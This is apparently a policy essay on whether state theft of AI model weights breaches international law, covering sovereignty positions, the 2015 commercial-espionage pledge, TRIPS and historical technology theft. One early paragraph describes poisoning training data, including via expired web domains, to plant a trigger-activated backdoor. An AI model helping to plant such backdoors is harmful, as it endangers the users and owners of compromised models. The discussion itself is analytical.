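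**Disabled servers.** This is the easiest case for the Tallinn experts, since servers that no longer work have lost their functionality. CCDCOE's *Scenario 09*, a worked example on economic cyber espionage, confirms that a state's sovereignty covers private as well as public infrastructure. Under Japan's statement, the victim might have to show that an AI cluster is critical infrastructure. For the United Kingdom, an outage at an AI company would probably matter only if hospitals, banks or the power grid depended on the model. Chatham House takes a similar view of a foreign state shutting down a large internet platform for three days. It sees no violation if users are only inconvenienced, but thinks there could be one if people relied on the platform to claim welfare payments.

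**Altered training data.** An intruder could corrupt a company's training data so that the finished model behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) cites research showing that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major models for as little as $60. The effects threshold fits this case badly because, although the model is arguably defective from the day of the intrusion, nobody can show it until the trigger appears, which may be years later. Kurosaki concludes that only a rule about access offers protection from the start.

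That is right when somebody breaks in, but an attacker can also poison training data without breaking in. He can put corrupted pages on his own website, or on an expired web address that he has bought and a dataset still points to, and wait for the company to download them. Nobody has accessed anything without authorization, so the African Union's rule would not cover this either.

Copying files from a defense ministry would not change the Tallinn result. Defense is plainly a governmental function, but the test is whether the operation interfered with that function, and a ministry whose files have been copied can still defend the country. Just Security quotes Costa Rica's reply that victims often can't tell whether malware in a government system is there to collect data or to do damage later, and that it remains a latent threat in either case. France goes further, writing that penetrating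 military systems in order to compromise its defense capabilities could even count as a use of force, which is a far more serious breach. That depends on the purpose of the operation, however, and copying a model to see what it can do would probably not qualify.

This last case may be the least promising politically for the victim, even though the ministry has a slightly better legal argument than the company. Governments expect one another to spy on defense ministries, as the American reaction to the theft of federal personnel records showed.

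The location of the servers matters in all five versions. The access rule protects systems on a state's territory, whoever owns them. If an American company keeps a copy of its weights in a Norwegian data center and spies steal it from there, they infringe Norway's sovereignty, not that of the United States. Austria has proposed that destroying government data stored abroad may violate the sovereignty of both the host state and the state that owns the data. But its proposal covers only data embassies, which hold official records under a special agreement, and not servers rented by an AI company.

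### Kurosaki's paradox

Kurosaki thinks these disagreements leave the states that own the best models in an awkward position. A strict rule of sovereignty protects a state's networks from foreign spies, but it also restricts the state's own spying abroad. The United States and the United Kingdom have preferred the freedom to spy. He argues that this preference has become a greater disadvantage now that they have AI systems they badly want to protect, because their legal positions give them no clear ground for calling the theft of those systems unlawful.

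He supports this with a list of official acts. In 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of advanced models, citing national security, although the government rescinded the rule that May. An executive order of June 2026 required federal agencies to treat the defense of AI systems as a priority. The declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative of December 2025, commits its current 24 signatories to protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access." Kurosaki argues that these acts imply that stealing a model is wrong, but that the United States has avoided adopting the legal position that would let it say so.

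In practice, the victim mainly loses the right to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take only in response to a prior breach. Kurosaki imagines an adversary copying training data from a joint military AI project of the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia. The British government could expel diplomats or impose sanctions, but on its own reading of the law it could not say that the intruder had violated its sovereignty. Allies could each punish the thief under their own laws without agreeing that the theft had broken international law.

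I think the tension is real but weaker than Kurosaki suggests. He distinguishes weights from the personnel records stolen in 2015 because the records were information about a capability, while weights are the capability itself. He concludes that a state whose weights are stolen "loses the capability." But the victim still has its model and has lost only exclusive possession of it. That loss may be very serious, but espionage has always caused losses of this kind. For example, the United States still had the atomic bomb after the Soviet Union obtained its design.

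The United States also has more flexibility than Kurosaki allows. In 2021 it stated that remote operations can be unlawful in certain circumstances, so after a theft it could announce that the theft was such a case. Kurosaki mentions a proposal that would help, under which an intrusion breaches sovereignty if it causes more than *de minimis* harm. A government that had put weights under export controls could cite those controls as evidence that it took the loss seriously. The United Kingdom would find this harder because it would first have to retract what two attorneys general said in speeches. Either government would then have to explain why its own agencies could still lawfully copy other people's files.

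### Is custom moving toward the access rule?

Kurosaki also expects customary law to keep moving toward the view that unauthorized access is enough for a violation. The African Union's Common Position is the main evidence. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024), an essay in a Harvard law journal, likewise argues that the effects threshold was never convincing and is now very difficult to defend against the declared view of 55 states. Austria has moved partway in the same direction. Just Security quotes China as saying that no state should engage in "ICT-enabled espionage," including the theft of important data. In July 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced a new position paper that adds respect for "digital sovereignty" to China's existing support for cyber sovereignty.

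Kurosaki argues that the customary rule survives even though states constantly hack one another, including some that condemn the practice. He relies on the *Nicaragua* judgment, under which a state that breaks a customary rule weakens it only by claiming that it was entitled to act as it did. American and British authorities have accused Russia's foreign intelligence service of the SolarWinds break-in, and China is among the states most often accused of spying over networks. Russia and China denied the operations, so on his account they didn't weaken the rule.

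Violations that states deny do not undermine a rule that already exists, just as shoplifters who deny stealing do not undermine the law of theft. But here the question is whether states have made a rule at all, and widespread contrary practice is a reason to doubt that they have. States may also deny break-ins more out of embarrassment or a wish for secrecy than because they believe break-ins are unlawful.

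A bigger problem for Kurosaki is that several governments have openly made the claim that, by his own test, would weaken the rule. The United Kingdom says that no separate rule of sovereignty applies to hacking, and the United States, Canada and New Zealand have argued that international law does not regulate pure espionage. Kurosaki acknowledges that custom isn't decided by majority vote and depends on the states whose interests are specially affected. Those states surely include the countries where the leading AI companies keep their weights. International law also generally lets a state stay outside a custom if it objects clearly and consistently while the custom is forming.

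The legal weight of these published positions is also uncertain. Scottish Legal News' *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions* reports on a study urging governments to clarify it. A position paper may state what a government believes the law is, or what it would like the law to become. Kurosaki's other evidence is weaker still. He suggests that laws requiring companies to store data domestically may come to support the access rule, because governments justify these laws by their authority over data on their territory. Hardly anyone disputes that authority, but accepting it doesn't settle whether copying the data from abroad is unlawful.

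The access rule has considerable declared support, but it is too early to call it binding custom, especially for the states that reject it. If China stole an American model, it would be doing what it has said no state should do, yet the United States could not easily call the theft a breach of international law without revising its own view.

Kurosaki expects AI to persuade powerful states to accept a rule that makes all unauthorized access a breach of international law, because it gives them more to protect. But these states have several reasons to keep resisting. They may give up more than they gain, since the rule would restrain a government that takes legal advice before it spies, while a rival that denies its operations could carry on much as before. The United States would presumably also want to know how far foreign AI programs have advanced, and reading their files is one way to find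 out. The rule would also hinder defensive operations. Japan's new cyber defense policy authorizes officials to enter foreign computers and disable attacks launched from them, which would then need a separate legal justification.

Kurosaki recognizes that the American calculation depends on being the stronger side and would change if China caught up. It might also change if the United States lost a model it valued more than the intelligence it collects by hacking. Until then, Washington can avoid committing to a position. According to Kurosaki, it has opposed a dedicated group on international law within the new UN forum on cybersecurity, where other states could press it to choose one.

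## Does the promise not to steal for commercial gain cover model weights, and was it kept?

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal secrets for the benefit of domestic firms. Two months later, the G20 leaders adopted much the same rule. Because the rule deals directly with stealing companies' secrets, it can be applied to model weights without settling the argument about sovereignty. It would cover a government that stole a model and gave it to a domestic AI company. A government that kept the model for its spies or soldiers could argue that the rule did not cover the theft.

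### Spying for security and spying for companies

The promise rests on a distinction the United States had drawn for years, that a government may spy on a foreign company for its own security but not to help its own companies compete. Under this view, an intelligence service may read a missile maker's files to learn what its country would face in a war, but may not pass the missile's design to a manufacturer at home.

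Presidential Policy Directive 28, which Obama issued in January 2014, made this official policy. It allowed American agencies to collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the security of the United States or its partners and allies, and never to give American companies a competitive advantage. A footnote added that some economic purposes, such as detecting sanctions violations, did not count as competitive advantage.

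James Woolsey, a former CIA director, acknowledged in 2000 that the United States spied on foreign businesses and stole economic secrets. He gave three reasons: to see whether sanctions were working, to watch civilian technology that could go into weapons, and to catch companies paying bribes. The second reason would cover a frontier model, so by American standards the CIA could copy a Chinese company's weights to find out what the model might do for the Chinese military.

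The distinction is also convenient for a country with many private companies. An American agency that stole an aircraft design would have to decide which American manufacturer to give it to, and the others would object. A government that owns the leading company in an industry doesn't have this problem.

### What the two presidents agreed

At a joint press appearance with Xi, Obama announced the agreement, under which neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property," including trade secrets, for commercial advantage (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). The written version, in the White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), limits the promise to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors." The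 two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious hacking and to set up a regular high-level dialogue, according to Rennack and Theohary's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, a summary for the US Congress.

At their 2015 summit in Antalya, Turkey, the G20 leaders affirmed in their communiqué that "no country should conduct or support ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property" (ICT is information and communications technology). The paragraph, which Lawfare reprinted, repeats the condition about intent but omits the word "knowingly."

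Neither text is a treaty. Obama called the first a "common understanding," and the G20 leaders wrote "should" where a treaty would normally have "shall." A state that breaks a political promise like this may lose trust and suffer diplomatically, but the breach alone does not violate international law or entitle the other side to take countermeasures.

A lawyer could still argue that the promise is legally binding. The ICJ has accepted that a joint communiqué can be a binding agreement, and that a public statement can bind the state that makes it, if the state meant to bind itself. That intention is hard to find here. At the same news conference, Obama said that the rules in this area were "not well developed" and that he hoped the two countries would help build clear and enforceable ones. He is unlikely to have said this if he thought the promise had just created such rules.

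The promise might also matter to customary law. If enough governments treated commercial theft as unlawful, their statements could supply the *opinio juris* for a new rule. But when several governments accused China in 2018 of breaking the promise, they mostly spoke of commitments and norms. The UK government's *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign* described the hacking as "inconsistent with" the G20 commitment, which is a weaker charge than breaking the law.

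### Applying the words to a theft of weights

The promise covers only "cyber-enabled" theft. It clearly applies to an intelligence service that hacks into an AI company and copies its weights. It does not apply to an engineer who describes a training method to a foreign agent in person, so it is weakest for algorithmic secrets, which can be shared this way. It is unclear whether the promise covers an employee who copies the weights to a portable drive and carries it out of the building. That theft involves a computer, but so does nearly all theft by office workers.

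Secret weights should count as intellectual property under the promise. Copyright protection for them is doubtful because a computer, rather than a person, sets the numbers, but the promise also explicitly includes trade secrets and confidential business information. The promise would not cover weights that a company had already published.

The next condition is that a government conducted the theft or knowingly supported it. Many states use contractors, which makes it harder to prove what the government knew. According to Obama, Xi told him that Xi could not guarantee the behavior of all of China's 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this and said he could not vouch for every American either. That is reasonable, but it also gives a government an obvious excuse when its contractors are caught.

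Intent is the hardest thing to prove. If a ministry steals weights and gives them to a domestic company to sell, it has plainly broken the promise. If an intelligence service steals the same weights to translate intercepted calls or find flaws in foreign software, no company gains a competitive advantage, so the promise doesn't apply. But suppose the army steals the model and asks a private laboratory to adapt it for military use. The laboratory's engineers learn a good deal from the work, and two years later its commercial models are much better. The government can truthfully say that it had a military purpose. The promise depends on the thief's intent and has no clause about what happens to the stolen material afterward.

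A government might also publish stolen weights online. This would hurt the owner badly and help every other AI company, including those in the government's own country. The phrase "competitive advantages to companies" might be read to cover this, but the government could answer that it had favored no one.

Other technologies raise the same difficulty. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), a security company's study of Chinese hacking, is the main evidence on the promise's early effects. The company often saw hackers go after data, such as navigation technology, that could serve military, security and economic ends equally well. It thought such cases were hard to classify without knowing how the thief eventually used the data. In a memorandum of March 2018, printed in the Federal Register (2018), President Donald Trump likewise described Chinese hacking as serving the country's scientific progress,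 military modernization and economic development.

A frontier model mixes commercial and security uses more than a navigation system does, because a thief can use the same file both to write advertisements and to look for weaknesses in an enemy's networks. The more often the US government calls advanced AI a matter of national security, and puts export controls on it for that reason, the easier it may also become for a foreign intelligence service to call an American model a legitimate security target.

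Proving a commercial purpose would take evidence from inside the thief's government, or a product that plainly came from the stolen model. If a company sold the model to the public, outsiders might be able to identify it by comparing its answers with the original's. The promise allows an intelligence service to run the model on its own servers, and that use would leave much less evidence.

### Could trade law do better?

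Unlike the 2015 promises, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) is a treaty that binds both the United States and China. Article 39 requires members to protect undisclosed information if it is secret, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if whoever controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Frontier weights would usually qualify for protection. An accused state might argue that an AI company with weak security had not taken reasonable steps to protect them, but the treaty requires only steps that are reasonable in the circumstances, and a company doesn't lose its protection merely because a very capable attacker got in.

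Article 39 of TRIPS builds on Article 10*bis* of the Paris Convention, an 1883 treaty on industrial property. Article 10*bis* requires states to protect one another's nationals against unfair competition, which it defines as acts of competition contrary to honest practices in industry or commerce. Typical examples are passing off one's goods as a competitor's or spreading lies about a competitor's business. Article 39 applies this rule to secrets by requiring that their owners be able to stop others from acquiring or using them by dishonest commercial means, such as breaching a contract or persuading an employee to betray a confidence.

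David Fidler, an American international lawyer, argued in 2013 that WTO rules generally require members to do things within their own territory and do not govern what they do outside it. The WTO's TRIPS agreement requires China to give an American company a way to sue a Chinese competitor that uses the company's trade secrets. It doesn't follow that TRIPS forbids Chinese intelligence officers to copy files in California, though another law might.

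The phrase "honest commercial practices" is also difficult to apply to an intelligence service, which is not a competitor. If the service keeps the model for its own analysts, it is hard to identify any act of competition. Trade law thus raises the same distinction between security and commerce that the United States draws. A state might also invoke the security exception in TRIPS if the theft came during a serious international crisis.

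TRIPS is more useful once a company exploits the stolen weights. It also covers third parties who acquire a secret when they knew, or were grossly negligent in failing to know, that someone had obtained it dishonestly. If a Chinese company sold a service built on a stolen American model and Chinese courts refused to hear the owner's case, the United States could complain about China's failure to act on its own territory, though it would still have to prove where the model came from.

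The United States also seems to have doubted the trade-law route. In 2018 it took China to the WTO over the terms on which foreign companies had to license their technology, but it dealt with the hacking of companies through an investigation and tariffs under American law.

### Does the line favor whoever is ahead?

One complaint about the American distinction between commercial and security spying is that it forbids the kind the United States needs least. A country with the leading technology companies has more commercial secrets to lose than to steal, and if it also has a large intelligence service, it has good reason to keep security spying legal. A country trying to catch up may see its technological dependence as a threat to its security, so the distinction looks artificial to it. After the Antalya summit, Obama openly described the G20 norms as "drafted by the United States," according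 to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*.

A rule can serve its author's interests and still be a good rule, and Brazil, India, Indonesia and China all accepted this one. A better test is whether the United States would keep to it after falling behind in technology. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a leaked report from the office of the US director of national intelligence that considered how intelligence agencies might help if the country lost its technological edge. The office replied that the report was an analytical exercise, not policy, and that the United States did not steal proprietary corporate information. Agencies plan for many things they never do, so the report proves little about what the United States did, but it suggests that at least some officials could imagine relaxing the rule.

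The documents leaked by Edward Snowden made the distinction harder to defend. In September 2013, Brazilian television reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had targeted Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. President Dilma Rousseff said this amounted to industrial espionage and had no security justification. In March 2014, the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. The agency reportedly wanted to find out whether Huawei had links to the Chinese army and to learn enough about its products to spy on the foreign customers who used them. *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA had obtained the source code of some products.

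American officials answered that the issue was how they used the information. After the Petrobras report, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said his agencies' collection of economic and financial information was no secret. He said they collected it to warn of financial crises and understand other countries' policies, and that they did not steal trade secrets for American companies or pass intelligence to those companies to increase their profits.

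This answer is consistent, and the published documents do not show the NSA giving Petrobras's or Huawei's secrets to a competitor. The big American oil companies did not bid when Brazil auctioned a huge offshore oil field in October 2013. But Huawei's source code was a trade secret, so the American government's position implies that taking a foreign technology company's most valuable files can be acceptable. A foreign government that copied an American AI model could use almost the same defense. The United States would then have to prove that the other government had used its copy for commercial gain, with very little evidence of what that government did with it.

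As Xi stated it, China's position was stricter than the American one. He told the news conference that China opposed both the theft of commercial secrets and "other kinds of hacking attacks." When he summarized the agreement, he said that neither government would engage in or knowingly support the online theft of intellectual property, and left out the condition about commercial advantage. Taken literally, his summary would forbid stealing model weights for any purpose, including intelligence. But the omission is weak evidence of a broader promise, because he was summarizing through an interpreter, and two months later China joined a G20 communiqué that included the condition.

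Chinese officials and state media have also called the American position hypocritical. FireEye quotes a May 2014 editorial in the state-run newspaper *Global Times* that said Snowden's disclosures had shown American "hypocrisy and arrogance." When the United States charged five Chinese officers that month with hacking companies, China rejected the charges and accused the United States of large-scale hacking whose targets also included companies.

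### Fewer break-ins, starting before the promise

FireEye's figures suggest that Chinese hacking fell a great deal around the time of the agreement. The company studied 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and found 262 network compromises between early 2013 and mid-2016. It counted a compromise whenever a group got into a victim's network from outside. American organizations were affected by 182 of the compromises, and organizations in 25 other countries by 80.

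FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that the monthly figure fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports a 90 percent fall in two years, and adds that American security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its promise.

The dates do not fit that conclusion very well, because the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi and Obama met. FireEye saw another drop just before Xi's visit, possibly because somebody wanted to avoid an embarrassing discovery. The company described the agreement as "one point amongst dramatic changes" that had been under way for years.

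FireEye's monthly figures probably count every break-in still in progress, not only new ones. Its graph is labeled "active network compromises," and if the 70 shown for April 2014 were all new, that month would account for over a quarter of the 40-month total. If the figures do include ongoing break-ins, an intruder who stayed in a network for six months would appear six times, and some of the fall may reflect companies removing intruders sooner.

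FireEye could see only the networks of its customers and of companies that called it in after an attack. The blog emptywheel pointed out that FireEye did not show where the decline had occurred, and that the recent figures might rise as companies discovered old intrusions. Victims often take months to notice a break-in, so counts for the most recent months are usually too low.

FireEye had no obvious commercial motive to exaggerate the fall, because it sold protection against this kind of hacking. Later in 2016 it cut its annual revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million. It blamed the cut partly on smaller and shorter incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*.

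Most importantly, FireEye counted break-ins at both public and private organizations, whatever their purpose. The promise allowed China to keep spying on governments and arms makers, so a proper test would count only thefts meant to help companies.

FireEye's descriptions of individual cases show why it would have been difficult to separate commercial theft from security spying. It listed ten sets of company intrusions that continued or began after the agreement, and did not report seeing trade secrets leave a network during that period in any of them. In three, the intruders had at some point gathered files, probably to remove them. Two of these involved navigation projects, and the third involved technology used in American military projects. All three could count as security spying, so even taking the files might not have broken the promise.

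The American government was more cautious than the security companies. In November 2015, two months after the agreement, an American official said there was no sign that China had stopped hacking companies, according to the IP Commission, an American group that studies intellectual property theft. In June 2016, a senior official quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US* was still not ready to say that China was complying fully.

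### The APT10 case

By 2018 the American government had concluded that China was still stealing companies' secrets. According to a State Department statement to Inside Cybersecurity, a trade investigation that year found that China conducted and supported break-ins at American companies to get trade secrets. On December 20, the Justice Department announced charges against two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. It accused them of hacking companies as members of APT10, a group it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service.

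APT10 reached many companies efficiently by hacking managed service providers, which businesses often pay to run their computer systems. A provider needs access to its clients' systems, and hackers who get into the provider can use that access to enter the clients' networks. *Chinese Actors Compromise Global Managed Service Providers* (Pompeo and Nielsen, 2018), a statement by the US secretaries of state and homeland security, reports victims in at least twelve countries. An AI company that lets an outside firm manage its servers takes the same kind of risk.

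According to the Justice Department's announcement, *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With the Ministry of State Security Charged*, the group's intrusions began more than a decade before the announcement and continued into 2018, well after the promise. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the intrusions violated the promise. In his speech, *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, he argued that many of the targets worked in industries that the Chinese government had chosen to promote under its "Made in China 2025" plan.

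That is only indirect evidence of a commercial purpose. It is weak for industries such as aerospace and telecommunications, where any large country might want foreign secrets for its armed forces, and stronger for others on Rosenstein's list of victims, such as packaging and mining. But Axios' *DOJ indicts 2 Chinese agents for hacking U.S. organizations* (2018) reports that the same group also stole the personal details of more than 100,000 US Navy personnel. A single group may well have worked for both commercial and military purposes, and if it stole from an AI company, investigators could infer almost nothing about its purpose from its choice of victim.

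Rosenstein added that over 90 percent of the department's economic espionage cases in the previous seven years involved China. That figure covers only cases that American prosecutors found and chose to bring, so it can't show whether theft rose or fell after 2015. No court has tried the two men, so the case against them remains an accusation. But other governments reached the same view of the group. Britain attributed the campaign to APT10 with the highest level of probability its experts use, and said that China had also broken a separate promise it made to Britain in 2015. The Australian Government's *Attribution of Chinese cyber-enabled commercial intellectual property theft* (2018) linked the group to the same ministry.

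China called the accusations "slanderous" and urged the United States to drop the charges, according to City AM's *China rebuffs accusations of major cyber hacks on UK and US*. China did not claim that commercial theft was lawful, so under the *Nicaragua* test its denial did little to weaken any rule against such theft.

### Why did the break-ins fall?

The decline began a year before the promise, so the promise cannot have started it. The promise may have made the decline deeper or longer, but FireEye's figures combine commercial theft with other spying. They therefore don't show whether commercial theft fell faster than other spying after September 2015, as one would expect if the promise had worked.

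American pressure fits the dates better. The United States charged the five Chinese officers in May 2014, just before the fall began. In April 2015, Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions on foreign hackers, and by that September newspapers were reporting that he was about to sanction Chinese companies. NDTV reports that Kevin Mandia of FireEye thought the threat of sanctions had helped, along with the other causes. If so, China may have made the agreement to avoid sanctions, and its good behavior may have depended more on the threat than on the promise.

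China's internal reforms also fit the early dates. Xi was centralizing the armed forces and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. FireEye expected the changes to eliminate "criminal and unauthorized use" of those resources, which would have included military hackers stealing secrets for companies on the side. Xi had little reason to refuse Obama's request, since he was already stopping much of what Obama wanted stopped. At the end of 2015 he also moved the military's hackers into a new force, a large reorganization that could have interrupted their work for a while.

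If American threats caused the decline, hacking should have fallen mainly against American companies, while a reorganization in China should have reduced it everywhere. FireEye saw a decline across the United States and the other countries combined, which slightly favors the reorganization, but it did not publish separate trends.

The hackers may also have become better at hiding, though FireEye found no coordinated change in their methods. One group kept attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools throughout, while another replaced many of its tools after a public report exposed one of them. The best evidence that hackers were hiding better is the APT10 case. According to Axios, the indictment accuses the group of attacking service providers from 2014 onward, so the campaign ran through the months when FireEye's count was falling. Yet FireEye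 did not describe any victim in its list of corporate break-ins as a managed service provider. The accused in that case allegedly worked with the civilian intelligence service, whereas the officers charged in 2014 belonged to the army, so some of the work may have passed to people who were harder to catch.

But APT10 does not account for the whole decline. Dozens of groups had become less active, and it is unlikely that they all learned to hide at once. Most likely, Chinese hacking of companies did fall for a time, mainly because of Xi's reforms and American pressure, while some of it continued out of sight. The promise probably made a smaller difference. It gave other governments an agreed standard to cite when they accused China in 2018, but it did not stop the hacking campaign behind those accusations.

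### The commitment in 2026

Neither the United States nor China appears to have formally withdrawn from the 2015 agreement, and both reaffirmed it at talks in October 2017. The G20 text also still stands. *Economic espionage in the AI age demands new responses*, a 2026 commentary in Australia's The Strategist, treats the norm as a current commitment and proposes that governments make clear that AI is not exempt. But the promise may not have had much effect. *State-sponsored economic cyberespionage and the risk to nations' prosperity*, a briefing note written for a later G20 summit, concluded that the threat had become "more significant than ever."

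Nobody has applied the commitment to stolen weights, because no government has publicly accused another of stealing them. The American accusations of September 2026 concerned distillation. If a theft of weights comes to light, the victim's government will want to call it commercial, while the accused government, if it admits anything, will want to say it acted for security reasons. The wording the two presidents agreed on in 2015 allows either description until someone finds out how the thief used the weights.

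## What did earlier state thefts of technology gain?

No theft of frontier model weights has been confirmed, but earlier state thefts of other technologies offer some evidence of how much a government might gain from one. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) recounts how two monks smuggled silkworm eggs out of China in the sixth century, probably inside bamboo canes, and the Byzantine Empire soon had a profitable silk industry. Most stolen technology takes far more work to use than silkworm eggs, which grew into silkworms and then produced more eggs.

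### The atomic bomb

In 1941 a committee of scientists told the British government that an atomic bomb was feasible, and Soviet intelligence obtained a copy of its report. According to The New York Review of Books, the historian David Holloway thinks the copy almost certainly came from John Cairncross, a British official. The report helped persuade Stalin to restart nuclear research in 1942, while the German army was advancing into the Soviet Union.

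Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, sent more valuable material after he moved to Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in 1944. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarizing Holloway's book, reports that Fuchs explained implosion, which detonates a bomb by squeezing its nuclear material with ordinary explosives. He also supplied a sketch of the American bomb with its components and important dimensions. Other spies worked at Los Alamos, including the engineer Oscar Seborer, whom historians did not discover for about seventy years, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

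Estimates of the time saved vary a good deal. Holloway thinks the secrets cut "months or even years" from the Soviet program. In 1994, the Federation of American Scientists put the saving at about two years, citing "some estimates."

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, although American analysts had considered mid-1953 the most probable date. The difference of nearly four years is a poor measure of how much time spying saved, because the forecast itself was poor. Burr notes in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that one group of analysts repeated the forecast about three weeks after the test, three days before President Truman announced it.

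A stolen design saves time only if the project would otherwise have had to wait for one. The Soviet Union also needed uranium, reactors to turn it into plutonium, and plants to process it, none of which spies could supply. Uranium that Soviet teams acquired around the end of the war saved at least a year by the Soviets' own account, which may be as much as espionage saved. A review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* puts the number of forced laborers who mined uranium and built the plants at half a million or more. Even with this effort and Fuchs's sketch, the first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima.

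The sketch also reduced the risk of failure, because it showed a design that had already worked. The physicists had good reason to copy it. According to the same review, Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, carried a list of physicists to execute if the bomb didn't explode.

Fuchs's information about the hydrogen bomb was much less useful, because it described an early American approach that led nowhere. Soviet physicists worked on a design they called the "tube" and did not find one that worked until 1954, after it became clear that the tube was hopeless. According to Burr, the first Soviet atomic bomb helped prompt NSC 68, a 1950 policy paper that called for massive American military spending.

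### Line X

By the 1970s, the Soviet Union was more than a decade behind the West in computers and microelectronics. In 1970 its leaders set up a KGB unit, Directorate T, to collect Western technology. The unit's officers abroad were known as Line X. Weiss, who worked on technology policy for the White House, describes the program from the American side in *The Farewell Dossier*.

Line X stole particular machines and documents that designers in Soviet defense industries had asked for. A government commission turned the designers' requests into instructions for the spies. In the late 1970s, the commission set aside about half a billion rubles a year for this, equivalent to $1.4 billion at the time, according to the US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The spies often traveled openly. About a third of one 100-member agricultural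 delegation to the United States were known or suspected intelligence officers, and a visitor to Boeing put glue on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

In 1981 France told the United States about Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated the stolen material. Vetrov, whom the French called "Farewell," had given them 4,000 documents. Weiss concluded from these that Line X had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its requirements. The Defense Department put the share met each year at only about a third, perhaps because many requests took several years to fill.

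Soviet ministries kept accounts of what they gained and claimed to have saved 1.4 billion rubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980. They estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved five years of development and the equivalent of $55 million. The U.S. Defense Department acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to exaggerate such savings to make themselves look important, but it still thought the totals were conservative. The department wanted tighter export controls, which gave it a reason to believe large numbers.

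Stolen technology shortened Soviet research, but the time needed to field a new weapon stayed about the same. The Soviet Union seems to have used the savings mostly to build more sophisticated weapons. It also remained behind the countries it copied. Its engineers copied Intel's 8080A processor so faithfully that they kept most of the part number. The Defense Department expected such copying to become harder as chips grew more complex, because a copier would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fit together, and master the manufacturing process. In 1994 Roald Sagdeev, who had been Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, wrote that the Soviets had trailed the West by 15 years in computers and microelectronics.

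Vetrov's documents included a list of what Line X still wanted. In January 1982, Weiss proposed supplying Line X with goods that would look genuine and later fail. According to Weiss, doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, faulty turbines in a gas pipeline, and defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory. Even if the Soviets had discovered the scheme, they would have had to wonder what else was defective. Weiss writes that they never discovered it, but this is hard to verify, and the scheme was his own idea.

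Western governments also expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, and Weiss says this caused Line X to collapse in Europe. The Soviet Union executed Vetrov in 1983.

### What the Stasi's files show

The communist bloc kept spying on Western industry after Line X's troubles. East Germany's foreign intelligence service, part of the Stasi secret police, received more scientific and technical information in 1988 than in any earlier year on record. The service's database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck, and Glitz and Meyersson used it to estimate what the spying was worth.

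The database lists 189,725 items of information from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Half of the informants delivered four items or fewer. The most productive informant, code-named "Froebel," worked at the East German embassy in Washington and delivered 5,344 items, which suggests that many of those items were not very secret.

Stasi staff had tagged each item with keywords such as "Microelectronics" or "IBM," which Glitz and Meyersson used to assign items to 16 industries. About two-thirds of the items they could place concerned office machines, computers and electronics. They compared the flow of information to each industry with its total factor productivity, which measures how much it produces from a given amount of labor and capital. East German industries that received more information gained ground on their West German counterparts, as would be expected if the spying helped.

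This alone does not prove that the spying was the cause. The Stasi may have concentrated on industries that the government already favored and that would have improved anyway. Glitz and Meyersson's main estimates allow for each industry's own research, using patent applications as a rough measure, and for how far behind it had started. They also tried two further methods:

- **Using only old informants.** They counted only information from people who were already reporting at the start of the period, whom the Stasi could not have recruited in response to later changes in an industry.
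- **Using informants who stopped.** Some sources suddenly went quiet. If an industry lost a source for unrelated reasons and then improved more slowly, the missing information was probably to blame.

Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the simple comparison. The spying also had no apparent effect on the productivity gap between West Germany and other developed countries, as one would expect if it helped only East Germany. But nobody knows why the informants stopped, and if the Stasi dropped its sources in industries that were already in decline, the second method would exaggerate the benefit.

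In the published version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. An East German industry that was 40 percent as productive as its West German counterpart, for example, would otherwise have been about 35 percent as productive. This was a respectable gain, but it took two decades of work by a very capable intelligence service, and most of the gap remained. Relatively few high-quality items accounted for most of the benefit, and industries that were already close to the West German level gained most.

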